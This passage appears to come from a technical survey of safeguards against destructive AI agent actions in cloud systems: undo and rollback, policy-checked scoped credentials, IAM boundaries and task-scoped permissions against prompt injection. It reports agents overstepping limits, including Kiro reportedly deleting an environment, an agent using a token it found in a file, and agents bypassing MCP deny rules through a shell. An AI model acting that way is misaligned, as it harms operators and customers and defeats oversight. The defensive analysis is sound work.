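μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each count matters. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the failure's severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues prove that a repair attempt therefore never leaves the failure more severe than before, a property they call Transactional No-Regression. The proof requires that only one agent makes changes at a time, that each attempt has a limited length, and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly.

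STRATUS's guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one example, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never receive the intermediate values, but customers would experience the disruption. GuardedAct tries to avoid this harm by testing the repair on a replica first. STRATUS has the advantage of measuring the real system's response, so it doesn't risk a false prediction from an incomplete dependency graph.

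Because STRATUS assumes that its actions can be undone exactly, it rejects those it can't recover from, such as deleting a namespace, or converts them into recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, which serves the same purpose as Railway's delayed deletion. It also previews commands with Kubernetes' dry run where it can. Even a system built around undoing mistakes therefore needs a check before it acts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that STRATUS cannot perfectly undo changes inside applications or in outside systems.

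If a destructive command did get past the rules, the severity measure might not detect it. Deleting old backups breaks no service guarantee, leaves every machine healthy and triggers no alert unless someone has set one up, so STRATUS would keep the change. GuardedAct's twin has the same weakness, because both systems evaluate an action by its effect on running services.

For ordinary repairs, undoing failed attempts can make a large difference. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, when it could undo its changes and try again. It solved 3 when it could try again but not undo its changes, and 2 when it had only one attempt. On a second set, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 problems with or without the undo. Restarting pods was enough to clear the alerts in 8 of the 18, so there was often no lasting damage to reverse.

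*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5 per cent of the failures, the highest rate in the comparison, which the researchers attribute to its ability to undo and retry. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6 per cent with the same model. When the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code's was almost unchanged at 76.3 per cent. They did not test STRATUS without undo, so it is uncertain how much undo contributes with the newer model. The repair rates also do not account for damage to data.

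Few agent products can reverse effects outside their own environment. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public information on 38 harnesses and runtimes and found none that offered actions to undo changes an agent had already committed to external systems. Most relied on human approval, sandboxes and restoring local files. If an agent deleted a database through a cloud API, restoring local files would not bring the database back.

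Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also cause new harm. If the agent's restored memory does not include a request it has already sent, the agent may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research systems that address this by recording external effects. One of them, Planarian, stores a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. For the PocketOS volume, that action would have been restoring a recent copy, which only Railway's staff could do.

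## OpenKedge: a check against live state, then a temporary credential

GuardedAct and STRATUS both find out what a repair does by trying it, on a replica or on the real system. OpenKedge, which Jun He and Deying Yu proposed in April 2026, instead looks up what currently depends on the resource an action would affect and applies a written rule. If the rule allows the action, the agent gets a short-lived AWS credential that permits only that action, a strict form of least privilege.

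### From an intent to a credential

An agent under OpenKedge has no lasting permission to change anything. It submits an intent, which is a structured description of a proposed change. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a later version in which the intent names an action, a target, parameters and a reason. In one example, an agent asks to terminate a machine and gives "Memory exhaustion" as the reason.

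OpenKedge then collects information about the target. On AWS, it gets the connections between resources from AWS Config, which keeps an inventory of an account, and the current traffic from Elastic Load Balancing, which spreads requests over several machines. A policy engine checks the intent and this information against rules written in Cedar, a policy language from AWS. Cedar returns allow or deny, and an administrator can mark rules so that the cases they cover go to a person.

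An approved intent becomes an execution contract, *C* = (*a*, *r*, *t*), where *a* is the permitted action, *r* the resource and *t* the time limit. AWS's Security Token Service (STS) issues a temporary credential with the same limits. OpenKedge also logs the intent, the information it used, the decision and the outcome, so an auditor can work out why it allowed a change.

The proposal's example rule comes from Riftront, a test platform that both people and agents update. The rule stops an agent from changing a record's status if a person changed it within the last hour and the agent's trust score, a running measure of its reliability, is below 0.8. An agent with a score of 0.9 could therefore overwrite a change that a person made a minute earlier.

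### Terminating an instance

In the proposal's main cloud example, an agent submits a request to terminate an instance (a virtual machine) that it has identified as unused. The request is correctly formed, but other services depend on the machine. OpenKedge finds these dependencies in the AWS Config inventory and rejects the request.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) lists the data such a check needs: the map of connected resources, current traffic, the machine's owner, any protection tags, and whether an incident is under way. The last item matters because a machine with no traffic may simply be out of service while an engineer repairs it.

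A Cedar rule for this case might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"Agent",
  action == Action::"TerminateInstance",
  resource
)
when {
  context.dependent_services == 0 &&
  context.recent_requests == 0 &&
  context.open_incidents == 0
};
```

Writing this as a `permit` rule is safer than writing a `forbid` rule for machines in use, because Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate. If the inventory failed to supply the number of dependent services, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule, and a broader `permit` rule could let the request through. With the rule above, Cedar would refuse the request after the same failure, because it denies anything that no rule permits.

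Neither version helps if the inventory is missing a connection and therefore shows zero dependent services. For example, AWS Config records which disks and network an instance uses, but not which programs on other machines connect to it. The later design by He and Yu adds a separate dependency database, which somebody has to keep complete.

Suppose the machine really is unused and the rule permits its termination. The temporary credential could then carry this policy:

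```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0abc1234567890def",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-04-20T10:05:00Z" }
    }
  }]
}
```

The long string after `Resource` identifies one instance in one account. OpenKedge attaches the policy when it assumes a role at AWS, and the resulting credential permits only actions that both the role and the policy allow. The time condition is necessary because AWS's shortest session for an assumed role is 15 minutes, and OpenKedge allows only five minutes for a termination. OpenKedge itself enforces the five-minute limit in its broker, the component that issues the credentials.

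AWS refuses the request if the agent uses this credential on a second instance or tries to stop or resize the first one. For either, the agent has to submit a new intent, which starts another check. AWS applies these limits however the agent sends the request, so this part of the design avoids the main weakness of Shadow Executor's wrapper.

The role behind the credential needs permission to terminate every instance that OpenKedge might approve. The agent must not be able to assume that role directly, because it could then leave out the restrictive policy. The agent must also have no other credential with broad rights, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file.

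The contract also cannot specify a request's options. At DataTalks.Club, the options in the deletion request determined whether the snapshots survived. A contract for that deletion would name the action, the database and a time limit, so it could match a request that kept the snapshots or one that deleted them. The later broker compares each call with the approved action, resource and time, and with any extra conditions, so an administrator could add a condition about snapshots. It also rechecks for traffic just before sending a termination, leaving less time for the situation to change.

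### What a lookup can find and what needs a simulation

In the notation *M*(*s*, *a*), OpenKedge's rule uses the current state *s* and the proposed action *a* but never calculates the resulting state. Whoever writes the rule predicts the result in advance. For example, a person would write "Do not terminate a machine that is receiving traffic" because they know that terminating it would disconnect its users.

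This works well when the harm follows directly from something OpenKedge can look up. In the proposal's second cloud example, an agent asks to shrink a cluster during peak traffic, and OpenKedge refuses. Suppose ten machines receive 900 requests a second and each can handle 100. Removing two would leave capacity for 800, so a rule that uses these numbers can block the change without a replica. It would be harder to write a rule that accounts for the overloaded machines slowing down and other services resending their requests.

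| Effect | Lookup of the present state | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A service that uses the resource loses it | Found if the map includes the connection | Found if the copy includes the service |
| The remaining machines can't handle the current load | Found if the rule includes their capacity | Found if the copy has recent traffic data |
| Slow responses spread to distant services | The map can list the services but not how badly they would suffer | Found if the model of how trouble spreads is accurate |
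| The provider deletes backups along with a disk | Found only if the rule's author knew about it | Found on the real service with copied backups; an emulator shows it only if its developer knew |
| A script deletes more than its name suggests | Not found from the name | Found if the copy runs the script on similar data |

OpenKedge can still limit the script in the last row. If the script runs with a credential for one instance, its other deletions fail. This limit doesn't apply to a cloud function with its own role, whether the credential comes from OpenKedge or any other broker.

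A live lookup has an advantage when configuration alone can't distinguish two resources. At DataTalks.Club, the production resources and their duplicates had the same addresses in Terraform, but students were using only the production platform. A traffic check could have told them apart, but it could have prevented the production resources from being deleted only if the agent had no other credential for deleting them.

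However, low traffic is weak evidence that deletion is safe. A machine that finished a month-long calculation yesterday may have no users or dependent services but still hold the only copy of the results. The rule above would permit terminating it. Old backups raise the same problem, as they do for GuardedAct's twin and STRATUS's severity measure. A safer rule would also require a recent copy of any data the deletion would remove.

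The version in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* adds a check on the agent's stated reason. If an agent asks to terminate a machine because of high processor use, but the machine is only 15 per cent busy, He and Yu's system rejects the request. This check might have caught the PocketOS agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging, if the agent had given that as its reason. But it could still approve a disastrous action if the stated reason is true, such as deleting a production database because it is short of memory.

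### Seven evaluators with the same information

In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu treat dependency checks and simulation as separate safeguards. They note that a dependency checker may not account for how much a service matters to the business, and a simulator may model ordinary operation correctly but miss a rule that protects a resource. Their prototype therefore has seven evaluators: two for policy, two for dependencies, and one each for risk, simulation and referral to a person.

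A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two of these classes, and a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes. Two policy evaluators, one dependency evaluator and the risk evaluator are enough to approve a high-risk change. The system could therefore approve a termination that the simulator rejected, unless the operator lets a single rejection block the request. The dependency and human classes can veto changes to protected resources, but the simulator cannot.

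All seven evaluators also receive the same file, which contains the request and the information collected about it. They can catch one another's mistakes in applying a rule or judging a risk, but if a connection is missing from the file, they may all make the same mistake.

### What the tests measured

The OpenKedge paper reports that the system blocked both requests when the two cloud examples were tested in simulation. It doesn't report the number of trials, a comparison with an agent that has ordinary permissions, or how often OpenKedge refused a safe request. A rule that always blocked terminating instances and shrinking clusters would also have passed both tests.

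In a separate run of 10,000 simultaneous proposals, policy evaluation took 11 milliseconds on average, calculating the system's state took less than 30 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, and throughput peaked at 3,200 changes a second. Repeated runs gave identical decisions. This makes the system predictable and easier to audit, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

It is unclear whether these times include querying AWS or issuing a credential. HashiCorp says a single query to a cloud provider takes hundreds of milliseconds. The later prototype usually gathers its information in under 20 milliseconds, partly from Redis, an in-memory data store. Some of its "live" state is therefore probably a stored copy, only as current as its last update. Even a one-second delay before a deletion would matter little.

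*Sovereign Agentic Loops* includes a larger safety test, with 7,500 routine intents and 2,500 unsafe ones on simulated cloud infrastructure. The rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe intents (93 per cent), and the check on the agent's reason blocked the other 175. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu do not give a rate of false refusals, but they mention replaying all 7,500 routine actions after execution, which suggests there were none. They produced the unsafe intents themselves by attacking a simulated model, so the perfect score shows that their checks cover the dangers they thought of, but it is weak evidence of how well the checks would handle unfamiliar ones.

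In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu compared their system with two baselines, ordinary AWS permissions and a policy check followed by execution under a broad credential. Of the 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 were unsafe or faulty, including 900 that lacked dependency data and 650 that relied on outdated state. Their listed metrics include unsafe requests that the system blocked but not safe requests that it refused. They caution that a perfect score on keeping requests within their limits means only that the mechanism worked as designed in a controlled test.

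According to He and Yu, the prototype stores its records in Amazon QLDB, a database service that AWS shut down in July 2025, ten months before the paper appeared. They may have run the tests long before publishing the paper, or the description may be inaccurate. The same two people wrote the original proposal and its follow-ups, and OpenKedge appears to have no independent implementation or evaluation.

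### What the proofs cover

OpenKedge's developers claim to prove that the system's state contains only valid changes that do not conflict. In their definition, the state is whatever OpenKedge calculates from its own log:

*Sₙ* = *f*(*E*≤*ₙ*),

where *E*≤*ₙ* is the list of the first *n* recorded events and *f* is the function that turns them into a state. The log accepts only events that match an approved contract. If an engineer deletes an instance through the AWS console, no contract matches the deletion, so the log leaves it out and the calculated state still includes the instance. The theorem remains true, but the log is wrong about AWS.

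"Valid" also means only that the rules approved the change. The developers acknowledge that people have to write these rules and foresee the dangers. They assume that the policy engine, the log and the components that collect information are trustworthy. They don't trust the agent, because they expect hostile text to take control of it sometimes. When that happens, the temporary credential limits the damage to what the rules would approve.

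He and Yu's *Sovereign Agentic Loops* explicitly states two further assumptions. Every change must go through the control system, so nothing else may hold a credential that can change the infrastructure. The collected information must also include everything needed to judge whether an action is safe. The first assumption is demanding but achievable, since an administrator can search for old credentials and revoke them. The second is much harder to satisfy because nobody can list all the connections missing from a map of the infrastructure.

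The second assumption is not needed to prove that the system executes only approved actions, but proving that those actions are harmless would require both that assumption and a correct set of rules. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu are more careful and write that their system "does not claim complete world knowledge".

### When the same symptom has two causes

Even accurate live data may not show which action is safe. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, give the example of a database with a primary server, which accepts changes, and replicas that copy it. If the primary stops answering, it may have crashed, in which case promoting a replica restores the service. But a network fault may only have cut it off from the monitoring system, and it may still be accepting changes from customers. Promoting a replica would then create two primaries with conflicting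 data.

Their system, PIEQ, keeps a list of possible faults. To tolerate *f* faulty sources of information, it rules out a fault only when at least *f* + 1 independent sources contradict it. It then allows only the actions in

⋂ *A*safe(*s*), for every *s* in *B*,

where *B* is the set of faults that remain possible and *A*safe(*s*) is the set of actions that would be safe if *s* were the real one. Promoting a replica is safe after a crash but not after the network fault, so PIEQ refuses it while both remain possible. It runs a read-only test to learn more, or asks a person. Five agents that read the same monitoring feed count as one source, which addresses the weakness of the seven evaluators.

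This caution can make a system useless. In an early pilot with 40 cases and five models, strict checking let through no unsafe actions, but it blocked the repair in all 19 incidents that called for one. The checker rejected 140 of the 284 proofs that the models submitted to support their actions, and the system ran none of the read-only tests that might have resolved the uncertainty. In response, He and Yu told the models what was wrong with a rejected proof and let them try again. They also had the system run more of these tests itself.

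They report that the revised system approved nothing unsafe as long as its assumptions held, though they labelled all the benchmark cases themselves. They also ran it on a real PostgreSQL database cluster. Patroni, the software that managed the cluster, has its own protection against two primaries, which stayed on during the tests, so the tests do not show whether PIEQ alone could prevent that failure.

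## The AWS Cost Explorer interruption and least-privilege access control

OpenKedge issues a new credential for each action it approves. Most agents instead use a role that someone set up long before the task, so a mistake can do as much damage as that role permits. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. AWS blamed a role with too many permissions. According to the Financial Times, the engineers had let an AI agent make the changes.

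### Two accounts of the interruption

The Financial Times published its report in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated its agents as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

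In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and said that it affected only Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

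The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon agent, Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company acknowledges the event but disputes where it happened. AWS's own wording was inconsistent, since its statement to Sherwood News began "These brief events", in the plural.

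Both accounts of the December interruption could be true, because the deletion required a role that allowed it and something that sent the request. Amazon is right that AWS would have carried out the same request from a person using that role, but this doesn't show that a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

Neither account describes what was in the environment, whether any data was lost, what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, or which permissions the role should have had. It is also unclear whether someone approved the deletion at a prompt or had turned the prompts off. Amazon does not say how long the interruption lasted, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* says that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion and the 13-hour interruption,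 this was a destructive operation in the sense used here, because the engineers could not restore the service quickly.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control separation of privilege and compared it to a lock that needs two keys. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. This matters because if a colleague approves an engineer's access to production and the engineer then lets an agent use it, nobody has reviewed what the agent does.

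A similar dispute followed at Amazon's retail business in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that the company's systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

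### How AWS combines its policies

AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it and no applicable policy explicitly denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference. But in Shadow Executor, only the first matching rule applies, so a misplaced rule can keep a rule below it from taking effect.

Several kinds of policy can apply to one request. The role's own policies grant permissions, and three others can limit them:

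- A permission boundary sets the most that one role can do. The security team attaches it to the role.
- A session policy limits one temporary credential. The program that requests the credential supplies it.
- A service control policy limits the users and roles in an account, or in a group of accounts. The organisation's central administrators set it.

When the role and the resource are in the same account and no policy on the resource itself grants access, the permitted requests are

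*P* = (*R* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) \ *D*,

where *R* is what the role's own policies allow, *B* what the boundary allows, *S* what the session policy allows and *O* what the organisation's policies allow. *D* is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies. If nobody has attached a boundary or session policy, it drops out of the formula. The symbol ∩ means that a request has to be in every set, so adding a boundary or a session policy can remove permissions but never add them.

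In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS recommends a session policy for each tool an agent uses. An agent with a broad role could then receive a read-only credential for a tool that only looks things up. Adding these policies requires control over the code of the agent or its MCP server. A company using a ready-made assistant such as Kiro or Claude Code can choose the assistant's role but can't insert a session policy into its calls, so it has to rely on a narrow role, a permissions boundary and the organisation's policies.

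### A role that can rebuild staging but not delete production

Suppose the online shop in the earlier examples stores its customers' baskets in DynamoDB. The table `staging-baskets` is for testing and `prod-baskets` is for real customers. An agent has to rebuild the test table whenever its structure changes, so an administrator creates a separate role for the agent with this policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
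  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "RebuildStagingTables",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "dynamodb:DescribeTable",
      "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
      "dynamodb:CreateTable"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/staging-*"
  }]
}
```

The asterisk stands for any ending, so the policy covers every table in this account and region whose name starts with `staging-`. The agent can delete `staging-baskets` and create it again. If it confuses the two tables and tries to delete `prod-baskets`, AWS refuses the request because no statement allows it, so the administrator did not have to write a rule about production.

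The administrator also attaches a permission boundary:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "StagingTablesOnly",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "dynamodb:*",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/staging-*"
  }]
}
```

The boundary grants no permissions, even though it contains the word `Allow`. It becomes useful if a colleague later attaches AWS's ready-made policy for full access to DynamoDB to try to fix an unrelated error. The table lists what AWS would do before and after that change.

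| Request | Policies in force | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `staging-baskets` | Original role policy and boundary | Allowed |
| Delete `prod-baskets` | Original role policy and boundary | Refused; neither policy covers the table |
| Delete `prod-baskets` | Full access, no boundary | Allowed |
| Delete `prod-baskets` | Full access and boundary | Refused; the boundary does not cover the table |
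| Delete `prod-baskets` | Full access, no boundary, and an organisation policy that denies deleting production tables | Refused; the denial overrides the permission |
| Delete `staging-baskets` | Original role policy, boundary and a read-only session policy | Refused; the session policy allows no deletions |

Giving an agent full access without a permissions boundary resembles the Cost Explorer interruption, in which, by Amazon's account, a role had more permissions than expected. A boundary protects against this kind of mistake because the agent could delete production only if someone made a second mistake in a different policy. Because the boundary allows only DynamoDB actions, it also prevents the agent from changing its own permissions.

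The example identifies tables by name because the agent could disguise a table by editing its tags but can't rename it, since DynamoDB has no operation for that. The restriction to staging tables applies to every action, so it also stops the agent from emptying `prod-baskets` one item at a time, which a rule that denied only `DeleteTable` would allow.

This role would be useless to an agent that has to repair production, which may have been Kiro's task. An administrator could let such an agent use `UpdateTable` on production tables but not `DeleteTable`. If the agent then tried to delete and recreate a table, AWS would block the deletion, and the agent would have to ask for help or find another way. The agent could still cause damage with `UpdateTable`, which can also remove an index and so break any query that relies on it.

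### Why agents' roles become too broad

Agents often inherit the permissions of the people who run them. A coding assistant on a developer's computer uses the credentials it finds there, and AWS warns in its post that developers often choose their own administrator role or even a production role for it. Those roles are broad because their designers expected a person to judge what to delete and when. An agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds without that judgement. A permission boundary on the shared role would restrict the developer as well as the agent.

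A narrow role is also harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary program. A reviewer can read a program's source code, list the API calls it makes and permit only those. An agent chooses its calls while it works, so a reviewer can see which tools it has but not which ones it will use. AWS therefore advises administrators to assume that an agent may use any permission they grant, and to decide how much damage would be acceptable if it did.

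Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe, but the assistant couldn't use it if the next task was to fix some code. The user can either keep issuing new tokens or issue one that covers everything.

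Permissions also accumulate because, according to AWS, developers add them when an agent gets a new tool and rarely remove the ones it no longer needs. Missing tags make this worse. If a policy lets an agent change only resources tagged `staging`, it fails on every untagged staging resource. The administrator can find and tag them all, which may take days, or remove the condition in a minute.

Asking a person to approve each additional permission may not keep an agent's access narrow. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that prompts seldom stop an agent, though it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since many of the requests may have been reasonable.

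### How much access goes unused

The available measurements all suggest that permissions greatly exceed what is needed, though few concern agents with cloud credentials. Parkinson and colleagues cite three measurements from other work, including a vendor's analysis of several clouds in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The vendor's figure should be treated with caution, and some unused permissions are still necessary. For example, a disaster recovery role may go unused for years but still need permission to restore a database.

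In a larger sample of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build and test code, 99.8 per cent had more privileges than they needed. This happened even though the jobs run fixed steps, which should make their needs easier to predict than an agent's. The percentage counts any excess, however small, so it does not show how dangerous the extra permissions were.

In the third measurement, researchers gave 11 agents a choice between tools in 544 scenarios. Six of them picked a tool with unnecessary privileges in more than 30 per cent of cases, even though a less powerful one would have done the job. This suggests that an agent with a broad role will sometimes use the extra access without any attacker telling it to.

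### Permissions that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) creates a new set of permissions for each task. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, Progent allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, so the language model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to allow messages only to the user. If one of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but no rule allows it to send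 email.

The hidden instructions could also cause the model to propose a rule that allows sending email. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. If the new set only reduces the calls the agent can make, Progent applies it automatically. If it would allow a call that the old rules blocked, someone has to approve it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, because the agent's permissions can only shrink without approval.

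Progent reduced the success rate of prompt-injection attacks in tests on two collections of attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates came from the rules the language model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

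*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause a policy update to loosen them. The criticism appears to address an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, hostile text can loosen the policies only if someone approves the expansion or has made approval automatic. The guarantees still depend on good policies, however. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to "fix the environment", a language model could reasonably conclude that the task requires permission to delete it.

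Progent's results do not show how it would handle a case like Cost Explorer. The attacks in its tests came from hostile text, whereas nobody has suggested that an attacker misled Kiro, and none of the tasks involved cloud infrastructure. The main tests also ran the agents on GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer but also outdated model, 6.8 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it, so a better model leaves less for the rules to prevent. Progent also checks tool calls rather than requests at the cloud provider. When a user adds it as a proxy, without changing the agent's code, it can't control the agent's built-in tools.

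### The cost of removing a needed permission

A system that removes permissions will sometimes remove one that the task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often this happens, using 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments, each task labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan compared two ways of reducing the permissions of an agent that started with all 15, giving high-risk permissions more weight.

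Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total of excess permissions. Adding a small language model that read the task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent. Most of the excess therefore consisted of permissions that the department needed for some tasks but not for the one at hand.

However, the 84.4 per cent also includes permissions that the system should not have removed. In 21 per cent of the test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly remove permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, wrongly removed a permission in only 11 per cent of tasks at its standard setting but granted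 an unnecessary one in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model. Neither model met both requirements at any of the six settings.

If a fifth of tasks stopped for lack of a permission, users would have a strong reason to ask for a broader role. The result is only a rough guide to real companies, because one researcher wrote the study, the company was invented, and the models classified descriptions of tasks that no agent carried out. Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned task description could also lead the classifier to grant too much access.

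Parkinson and colleagues propose letting the agent weigh these drawbacks itself. Under their scheme, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner sets. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful permissions use more of it. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9.

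The price also increases as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already acquired. One combination consists of exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or change something. An agent with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. The system refuses the third at any price. The organisation's security team, which sets these limits, can also forbid a single operation outright, such as deleting a repository. It could treat the deletion of a production database the same way.

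This should encourage the agent to choose a less powerful tool and to give back permissions it no longer needs, though Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether it does. They note that an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget, so the component that issues credentials has to enforce the limit.

These systems are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should report wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delays and compatibility with existing permission systems, as well as the number of attacks prevented. Shi and colleagues report attacks, completed tasks and the share of updates that need approval. Noyan reports wrongful refusals but not attacks.

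### Recognising requests that come from an agent

A developer and an agent that share a role normally look the same to AWS. In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, a post from March 2026, AWS describes two labels that can tell them apart. When an agent sends a request through an MCP server that AWS runs, the server marks the request with `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and with the server's name. An administrator could then add this statement to the developer's role:

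```
{
  "Sid": "NoTableDeletionThroughMCP",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

The developer can still delete tables directly, but AWS refuses the same request when an agent sends it through the MCP server. AWS adds the label itself, so the agent cannot remove it from requests sent through the server.

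AWS warns that an agent can avoid the label by running a shell command or a Python script, which goes straight to the service with the developer's credentials, so the denial does not apply. An equivalent rule would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its request from a shell, or the DataTalks.Club agent, which ran Terraform and AWS's command-line program. AWS recommends a narrow role for these cases, since a missing permission blocks the request however the agent sends it. It also suggests removing the shell from agents that only need MCP servers, though this would seriously restrict a coding agent.

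Companies that run their own MCP servers can have the server tag each temporary credential to mark the session as an agent's. Policies can then refer to the tag. This is less secure than AWS's label because the company's own server code sets the tag, so anyone who alters that code can omit the tag.

Older rules can also fail without warning. Administrators could once block agents by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but according to AWS's troubleshooting guide, those actions no longer have any effect, so denying them blocks nothing. Requests made through AWS's MCP servers may also go unlogged, because AWS classifies them as data events, which its audit log, CloudTrail, records only if the customer turns on that type of logging.

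In December 2026, a year after the Cost Explorer interruption, AWS announced IAM for Agents. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that the service gives an agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, so the agent no longer has to use an employee's permissions. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview of AWS identities that let access policies and the audit log distinguish between agents sharing one role. The preview supports two AWS hosting services, Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore, so it would leave out a coding agent on an engineer's laptop.

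A separate identity makes a narrow role possible, but somebody still has to decide what the role should allow. AWS announced another service, Greenlight, to help with this. Inside IT reports that Greenlight derives rules from a company's business processes, its security policies and its agents' past behaviour, and enforces them outside the environment where the agents run. Rules based on past behaviour could preserve unnecessary access that the agents have been using, so an administrator would need to review them before relying on them to protect production.

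## What simulation and least privilege each catch

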